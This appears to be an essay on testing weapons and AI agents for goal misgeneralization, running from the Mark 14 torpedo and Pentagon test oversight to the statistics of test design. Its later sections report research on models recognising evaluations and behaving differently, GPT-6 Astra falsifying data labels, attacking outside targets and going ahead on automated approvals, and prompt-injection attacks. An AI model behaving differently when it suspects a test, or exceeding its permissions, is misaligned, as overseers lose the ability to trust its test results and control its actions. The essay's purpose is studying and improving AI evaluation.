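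On 20 June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through fishing nets moored in King George Sound. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet deeper than set. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance replied that his men had not balanced the torpedoes properly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. On 1 August the Navy's torpedo station conceded that it had designed and tested the depth control badly.

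Fixing the depth didn't greatly increase the number of sinkings, because each fault had masked others. A torpedo that passed well below a ship gave no information about the contact exploder. Even at the right depth, the magnetic exploder could set a torpedo off before it reached the ship. Many captains, according to NavWeaps, secretly disabled the magnetic exploder once out of sight of land. Having disobeyed orders, they were unlikely to report exactly how their torpedoes had behaved.

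On 24 June 1943, Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic exploders switched off. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had developed the device as a young officer and now commanded submarines in Australia, resisted for a while before obeying. After that, fewer torpedoes exploded early, but more seemed to hit ships without exploding.

In July the submarine Tinosa stopped a large tanker, then fired 12 more torpedoes at it. None exploded, and the captain took his last torpedo home as evidence. On 31 August the Navy fired three torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii. Two exploded, and engineers took the third apart. They found that a light part in the contact exploder crumpled when the torpedo struck squarely but survived a glancing blow, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. At one stage the Navy had permitted only square shots, which would have made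 these failures more common.

### A test range and a training distribution

The parallel with a trained agent is fairly close. The Navy tested the Mark 14 in a narrow range of conditions, then used it with heavier warheads, in other magnetic fields and against other ships. Each time, something that had stayed constant in the tests turned out to matter. The bridge drone's engineers made the same mistake when they kept the river deep in every practice battle.

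Unlike the drone, however, the torpedo was not trained. Testing it in the Pacific would have revealed the exploder's fault without changing how the exploder worked, whereas adding fords to the drone's practice battles could change what the drone learned to do. Leaving a situation out of training is therefore worse than leaving it out of a test, because it can create a fault as well as hide one.

The contact exploder doesn't fit the parallel well either, because its fault had nothing to do with a distribution shift. A square hit would have crushed it in any ocean, and the Navy could have discovered this beside its own torpedo station. All three faults were also capability failures. The Mark 14 never steered skilfully towards the wrong target, whereas the CoinRun agent ran skilfully past the coin.

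Engineers could eventually identify the factors that mattered, such as the weight of the warhead, the angle of impact and the local magnetic field, and design for them. *A New Perspective* reports that a later exploder worked in magnetic fields from high latitudes to the equator, and presents this as vindicating Christie's basic idea. There is no such short list of the factors that a neural network's behaviour depends on. A torpedo also runs the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is no longer true of agents that reason about their graders.

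### Testers who don't answer to the programme

The Bureau had designed the torpedo, tested it and judged the complaints about it. In 1983 Congress tried to separate these jobs by creating the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York gun's test failures. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes that the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the people who run a weapons programme.

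In operational testing, a weapon's ordinary users operate it under conditions as close to combat as possible. The Army, Navy and Air Force generally run these tests themselves, while the director's office reviews their plans and reports independently on the results.

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, built to protect armoured columns from planes and helicopters. Its radar came from the F-16 fighter, but on the ground it had to pick out helicopters hovering near the treetops among echoes from trees and hills. By the time the gun was ready, Soviet helicopters also had missiles they could fire from beyond its range. The gun's early failures helped the case for the 1983 law, but the decisive operational tests, in which soldiers used the gun, came in 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then cancelled it. That kept an ineffective weapon out of the field, but the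 Army had already spent about $1.8 billion.

A developer's tests mostly check whether a product meets its specification. The bridge drone's recogniser could pass such a check by scoring 97.5% on photographs full of the same desert dust. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations.

Ordinary users help testers find problems because they don't know what the designers had in mind. An engineer who has spent three years on the drone will automatically avoid launching it toward the sun, but a tired private won't. Realistic conditions also bring in things that designers wouldn't have thought to include. Firing the Mark 14 torpedo as it would be used in combat was enough for the Navy to discover its depth problem, even without a theory about warhead weight.

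An opponent who is free to improvise looks for the weapon's weak points, as the Marines did with the Squad X recogniser. The adversary in minimax regret training plays a similar role, but people can invent situations that no simulator contains.

A tester's independence matters most after a test goes badly. Christie's career was tied to the magnetic exploder, and he defended it for longer than the evidence justified. Lockwood had no such tie, and his submarines were returning without having sunk ships. But an independent test helps only if someone acts on the results. Years before the 2003 shootdowns, operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. DARPA's X-62A flights were part of a development programme, so they were not operational tests.

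### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. It was meant to test new ways of fighting that relied on better information and communications. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. When their fleet approached, he attacked first, with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank 16 ships in the simulation.

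The controllers put the ships back and continued the exercise. They then restricted Van Riper, for example by forbidding him to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command in protest and objected when officials said the exercise had validated the new methods.

The organisers had practical reasons to restart the game. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live events, and a game that ended in its first days couldn't teach them much about the rest of the campaign. The simulation may also have made the boats more effective than real ones would have been. But the organisers could have treated the first attack as a finding, investigated it, and run the remainder as a separate exercise. Instead, they limited the opponent to moves that the plan could handle, so a win was weak evidence that the plan would work against an enemy free to choose its own moves.

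### Decisions made years earlier

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that explanations of military accidents pay too little attention to the years before a weapon enters service, when contractors write the software and soldiers have little say in it. Two existing theories concentrate on what happens afterwards. According to one, accidents are inevitable in complex systems where small problems spread quickly. According to the other, an organisation can prevent accidents if it defers to expertise and learns from failures. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions to the concept stage.

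The Pentagon has traditionally bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users try it near the end. Ding says this causes accidents because developers produce confusing controls, they don't learn how soldiers will really use the system, and changing the design is too expensive by the time soldiers complain. John Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, recalled that an insect could change the settings on one of its early interfaces by landing on it. The Army fielded that interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

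Ding's clearest example of the second problem is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut them short, which introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

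Specialists knew about the fault in the Patriot's computer and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Any crew could have told the engineers how long they left it on. The interceptor drone whose clock passed its training range also failed because its designers hadn't allowed for how long it would run in use.

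Ding's explanation competes with the two older theories but is compatible with the idea that machines are brittle. It suggests why a weapon's makers fail to prepare it for some conditions, even ones familiar to soldiers. Ding thinks sequential development may suit hardware better than software, because hardware fails in more predictable ways. The Mark 14 doesn't fit that view well, because it was a mechanical weapon, developed in secret on an island in Newport harbour, and its users' complaints went unheard in much the way he describes.

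Ding's evidence is four case studies. Three are accidents: the shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the USS John McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The fourth is software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers built in short cycles using feedback from users, with better results. But if developers of military software nearly always consult users late, nearly all software accidents will follow late consultation, whether or not it caused them. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many programmes that consulted users early and many that didn't. Ding also accepts that even users who take part from the start can't foresee every situation.

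Early advice from users could improve a trained weapon's training as well as its controls. Someone who had spent a summer by the river might have told the engineers about the ford while they were still building the simulator. If that person first saw the drone in its final test, the test might reveal that the drone had learned the wrong goal, but fixing this would mean retraining it.

### Written rules and the people to apply them

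The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines what a weapon does to its targets and how well equipment and crews survive being hit. A broader policy for all kinds of systems, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), took effect the same day. In February 2025 the department added a guidebook for developers' tests, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office responsible for the guidebook acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for it are still emerging.

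Then the department shrank the office responsible for the operational rules. In a memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. He wrote that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield for the United States.

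The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cut | Just after | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 | not given |
| Programmes per post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8, if the list is still 173 |

The ratios are rough because they leave out military staff and contractors, and the letter from Warren's office gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. By January the testing office had recovered some of its staff but had stopped monitoring about a third of the programmes. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes or ones outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Losing specialists makes it harder to recognise an unrealistic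 test, though staff of a shrinking office have an interest in reporting such risks.

Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, and that members of Congress demanded an explanation.

GAO's advice on testing resembles Ding's. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep collecting feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 by August 2026.

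On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's efforts to make its AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even three "don't know" answers are worrying, though, because monitoring is how an operator would notice a distribution shift that testers had missed.

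The Pentagon division that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and define the role of a council that did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes the schedule for adopting AI much shorter, requiring the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, so testing required only by a department manual may be less protected. Kane and Chaudhry think removing old barriers was necessary, but they object that the department hasn't built the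 capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They also argue that testing a system once is unsuitable for general-purpose models, which do a variety of tasks and change often.

In the o3 experiments, two checkpoints from a single training run behaved very differently after learning from the same documents, so a test of one version can be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

Thirty days may be long enough to find a serious fault. Lockwood got an answer quickly once he decided to use nets, and most of the Mark 14's 21 months went on disputes and on faults that hid other faults. But he knew what to measure, because captains had been reporting since the start of the war that their torpedoes ran deep. Testers of a new AI model would have to work out which situations to try before anyone had used it in the field.

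A 2025 proposal would make alignment a criterion of readiness, the standard armed forces use to judge whether units and equipment are fit for a mission. By the usual measures, a bridge drone would count as ready if it had charged batteries, a trained crew and a perfect score in daylight practice. An alignment criterion could also require evidence of what the drone does when guarding the bridge and stopping the enemy call for different actions. Commanders would then have a reason to ask for such tests before a war, while there is still time to retrain. The criterion would be much less useful if the drone's own programme office chose the situations and graded the results, as the Bureau of Ordnance did with its torpedo.

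## Designing tests that separate the goal from its proxy

Suppose testers fly the bridge drone on 300 missions and it stops the enemy every time. If the drone fails each mission independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the testers look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

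(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean missions, the testers can be 95% confident that the drone fails less than 1% of the time.

That confidence applies only to the mix of conditions they flew in. Suppose the river is low enough to ford on one mission in 1,000. The chance that 300 missions include no ford is 0.999^300 ≈ e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74, so about three times in four the testers never see the one situation in which guarding the bridge differs from guarding the river. They would need about 3,000 missions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 1% bound is still correct, because a drone that failed at every ford would fail only 0.1% of missions in this mix. But in a dry August, when the river is low every day, the same drone could fail every mission.

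Language models have rare failures too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have missed this failure about 60% of the time. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt described the harm that false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. By the same rule, its failure rate with that prompt is probably below 0.015%, but few weapons programmes could afford the 20,000 physical trials needed to establish a bound that low.

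Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, extend this reasoning from single trials to whole requirements, such as "stop fully at stop signs" or "avoid a sudden hazard". Each requirement has its own situations, its own score and its own pass mark. Testers draw requirements at random from a large collection and check each with a fairly small number of trials. To certify with confidence 1 − δ that the system misses at most a fraction ε of the requirements by more than a margin γ, they need

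requirements = 2 · ln(1/δ) / ε

trials per requirement = ln 2 / (2γ²)

and the system must pass every one. For 95% confidence, ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, that means 600 requirements with 35 trials each, or 21,000 trials. The number of requirements is twice what the simpler rule would give, because with so few trials a system can pass a requirement by luck up to half the time.

This method lets a rare hazard count for as much as an ordinary day, because each can have its own requirement. But the certificate applies only to the collection from which testers drew the requirements. If all six hundred requirements assume a deep river, testers learn nothing about how the drone handles fords. The certificate also applies only while the system stays unchanged, so if engineers retrain the drone after it fails, they need to draw new requirements.

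### Building the scene instead of waiting for it

Testers who suspect that the drone guards only the bridge can add a ford to the simulator and send the enemy across it. If the drone fails 90% of such missions, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three in a row, so testers need far fewer than 3,000 missions.

Deciding which scenes to build is the hard part. Testers can use the training records to list everything that was nearly always true when the agent earned its reward. For each item, they work out how an agent pursuing it would behave differently from one pursuing the intended goal. They take a scene the agent handles well, change one thing at a time, and run each version repeatedly. They record both what the agent pursued and whether the mission succeeded.

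Suppose engineers trained a second drone to attack enemy trucks and leave civilian vehicles alone. In every practice battle, the enemy trucks drove along a road in a column, while the civilian vehicles were parked alone in farmyards. So the drone might have learned to attack vehicles on roads, moving vehicles or columns, any of which would have earned it a perfect score. The table shows what the drone would do under each possible goal.

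| Scene | Enemy trucks (intended) | Vehicles on roads | Moving vehicles | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy column driving on a road | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Enemy column driving across a field | Attack | Ignore | Attack | Attack |
| Enemy column parked on a road | Attack | Attack | Ignore | Attack |
| One enemy truck driving on a road | Attack | Attack | Attack | Ignore |
| Civilian column driving on a road | Ignore | Attack | Attack | Attack |

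The testers run each scene 30 times in the simulator. If the drone attacks in 29, 2, 28, 29 and 27 runs, in the order of the table, only "vehicles on roads" fits these results. The test takes 150 runs, half as many as the 300 clean missions.

Before concluding that the agent learned the wrong goal, the testers have to rule out a loss of capability. Trucks in a field drive more slowly, raise dust and appear against a different background, so the recogniser may have missed them. As with the drone that followed aid convoys, the recogniser's labels would show whether the failure lies in the recogniser or the policy. Running a slow, dusty column along a road would show whether speed and dust alone can cause the failure.

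Another useful scene puts the enemy column in the field and the civilian column on the road at the same time. A test that scored only the mission would record that the enemy escaped, but the flight path would show that the drone passed over the enemy trucks to attack the civilians. A drone pursuing the wrong goal can also get full marks, because if the enemy column crosses the field and then joins a road, the drone will destroy it there.

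Changing one feature at a time can miss failures that appear only when two features change together. Suppose the drone attacks any enemy truck that shows at least two of three signs: it is on a road, it is moving, or it is in a column. Removing one sign always leaves two, so the drone passes all four scenes with enemy trucks in the table. But it would ignore a single enemy truck parked on a road. Testing every combination of three yes-or-no features takes only 8 scenes, but ten features take 1,024 scenes, or 30,720 runs at 30 runs each. Changing each pair of the ten features takes 45 scenes, which seems a sensible compromise.

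OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied only what the instructions said about internet access. The model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer rule therefore prevented most of the attacks, but not all. At the lower rate, a test of 300 runs would have had about a 30% chance of finding none.

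### What the list leaves out

The people who write the list of candidates often also built the training, so they are likely to overlook the same things twice. A team that didn't consider the depth of the river when programming the simulator is unlikely to consider it when planning the test. Independent testers bring different assumptions, though they can't list everything either.

Some test scenarios are easy to think of but too dangerous to stage. An army won't send refugees through a live-fire range to check whether a drone spares them, and jamming satellite navigation near a city would endanger aircraft. Testers have to use simulations or inert weapons instead, and both can differ from the real thing in ways that matter. The Mark 14 torpedo's practice warhead, for example, was lighter than the live one.

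Opponents who are free to improvise can fool a system without a list of tricks to try, as the Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box to get past the Squad X machine. Each trick in such an exercise happens only once or twice, in uncontrolled conditions, so it gives testers a lead to follow up. They can then run a controlled test with the same Marine in the same field, 30 times with the box and 30 times without it.

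An automated search does something similar in a simulator. Minimax regret training uses such a search to choose what an agent trains on, but a tester can also run one on a finished agent, preferably with a search program that the developers didn't train the agent against. OpenAI did this with language models, keeping some of its automated attackers out of training to test whether Astra's resistance carried over to them.

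OpenAI also changed how it scores attacks. In one test, attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts they are allowed, which is far stricter than an average. In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks on average, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 300 would still have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. The strict count is usually the relevant one for a weapon, since an enemy will repeat whatever works.

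A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the search didn't sample scenes at the rate they occur in use. The search also can't vary anything the simulator holds fixed.

### When the system can recognise a test

The Mark 14 torpedo behaved the same way whether it was fired at a fishing net or a Japanese freighter. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about how companies evaluate AI, so it may detect that a task looks like an evaluation and behave differently.

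Developers can only reward behaviour that some grader has scored, so being graded is one of the things that coincided with good behaviour in training. To separate the two, testers need a situation in which the agent believes that nobody is checking. Not checking isn't enough to create one, so they have to change what the agent believes, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents.

For now, the problem mainly affects general-purpose models. A small policy that receives only a target's position and speed has no concept of a test, though some oddity of the test range may still affect its behavior.

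In the OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced how this kind of reasoning developed during the training of o3. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. Over a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share who wrote this stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose where the reasoning's length hardly changed.

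Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. The model reasoned about the evaluation more as training went on. This increase did not occur when they instead told it that a low score would block deployment.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the improvement in the log test meant that the model had become honest for the right reasons or that it had stopped writing down its metagaming.

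More recent measurements suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the scores don't show how often they would make it unprompted.

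A model can get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who only read the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer one was less aware.

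Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

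Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Anthropic reported in June that test awareness had so far had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5. But in November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still the right kind of experiment, because it changes only what the model has reason to believe about being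 tested.

A model may also behave more recklessly in a test than in real use if it thinks nothing around it is real. AISI could not tell how much this explained Astra's attacks on simulated targets.

One remedy is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had already given to agents, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra produce a new final turn using simulated tools. Another model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than its predecessor's 73. Excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement. However, replayed work contains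 only situations that have already come up.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour in a test is suspect and its written reasoning is incomplete, the obvious next step is to examine the network itself. This is becoming more urgent because models are gaining control over their written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.5 in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

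Inspecting models' internals has helped show that they can recognize tests without saying so. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to separate tests from real use. For the newer Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed the record of each automated audit. The readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because the 43% could include cases where the model behaved better because it suspected a test and cases where it behaved worse because it thought nothing was at stake.

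Checking such readings is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for a given run. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. What they told the model strongly affected how often it used the symbol. When they told it that it was not in a test, it used the symbol in less than 1% of answers on every question set they report for that condition.

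They then tried to predict the symbol from the network's activity before it appeared, using three methods:

- A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.
- The Jacobian Lens translates those numbers into words the model is inclined to produce.
- An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about them.

The best versions had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. On one of the four sets, all three did about as well as guessing. This was in some ways an easy case, since the model mostly reacted to obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But it was only one model, with an artificially trained habit, so other models may be easier to interpret.

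Changing the network's internal activity worked better than reading it. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with tests raised the share of answers containing the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8% on one set of harmful requests. Pushing it the other way cut the rate to 0.2%. A tester could use the second adjustment to make a model act more as it would in ordinary use, although the altered model isn't quite the one that will be deployed.

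These methods look for a single state that researchers already knew how to describe, "this is a test", and don't identify the agent's goal. In CoinRun, researchers could learn something about the goal from the critic because they knew in advance that its output represented expected reward. Nobody has a comparable readout that would distinguish "guard the bridge" from "guard the river" in a drone's policy, so for now inspection can supplement the test scene with the ford but can't replace it.

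### Stopping or asking when the situation is unfamiliar

If testers can't anticipate every situation that separates the goal from its proxy, the system might detect one during use and stop or ask a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this approach for cases where no such situation is available before use.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let a misgeneralizing agent in CoinRun and a maze ask for help from a mentor that had trained on the test levels. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did badly. A much simpler rule, asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it, did better. The detection methods probably struggled because the coin, the wall and the enemies are all familiar, and only their arrangement is new. A low river on a sunny day would also look familiar to the drone.

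The simple rule doesn't transfer well to the drone either, because a drone watching an empty bridge can't distinguish an enemy that has stayed away from one that is crossing upstream. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, can detect that the level hasn't ended.

Results with language models are more encouraging. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that agents tend to continue even when there is danger. Telling them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out bad consequences, raised their average safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. OpenAI gave its models a policy listing the actions for which they must pause and get the user's approval. In deliberately tricky office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful, the rate fell only from 3.4% to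 3.0%.

Asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if the agent waits for an answer. In AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it knew the messages were automated. A test of this safeguard should therefore include a scenario in which no person replies.

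Plaut and colleagues have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can ask a mentor for help less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. But the mentor has to be available to answer, and in war an enemy will try to prevent that.

Even with a working radio, operators could receive more questions than they can answer. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air, each encounters 60 new scenes an hour, and each classifies 1% of them as unfamiliar. That makes 600 questions an hour, and if each takes an operator two minutes, 20 operators would have to work without a break. Two minutes is also longer than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado.

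If the drone gets no answer, it needs a default action. Holding fire protects bystanders, and may be good enough for a drone hunting trucks. For a ship's gun facing an incoming missile, holding fire could let the missile sink the ship, while firing at everything unfamiliar could hit a friendly aircraft. An enemy who learns that a drone holds fire when it sees something unfamiliar will create such sights, perhaps by covering trucks with cardboard boxes.

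The lieutenant at the bridge also got no answer on the radio, but the order had given a reason for holding the bridge, and the lieutenant could use it to decide whether to stay or go. A drone that can detect only that a situation is unfamiliar has no such guide, so its designers must choose one response in advance for situations they couldn't foresee.
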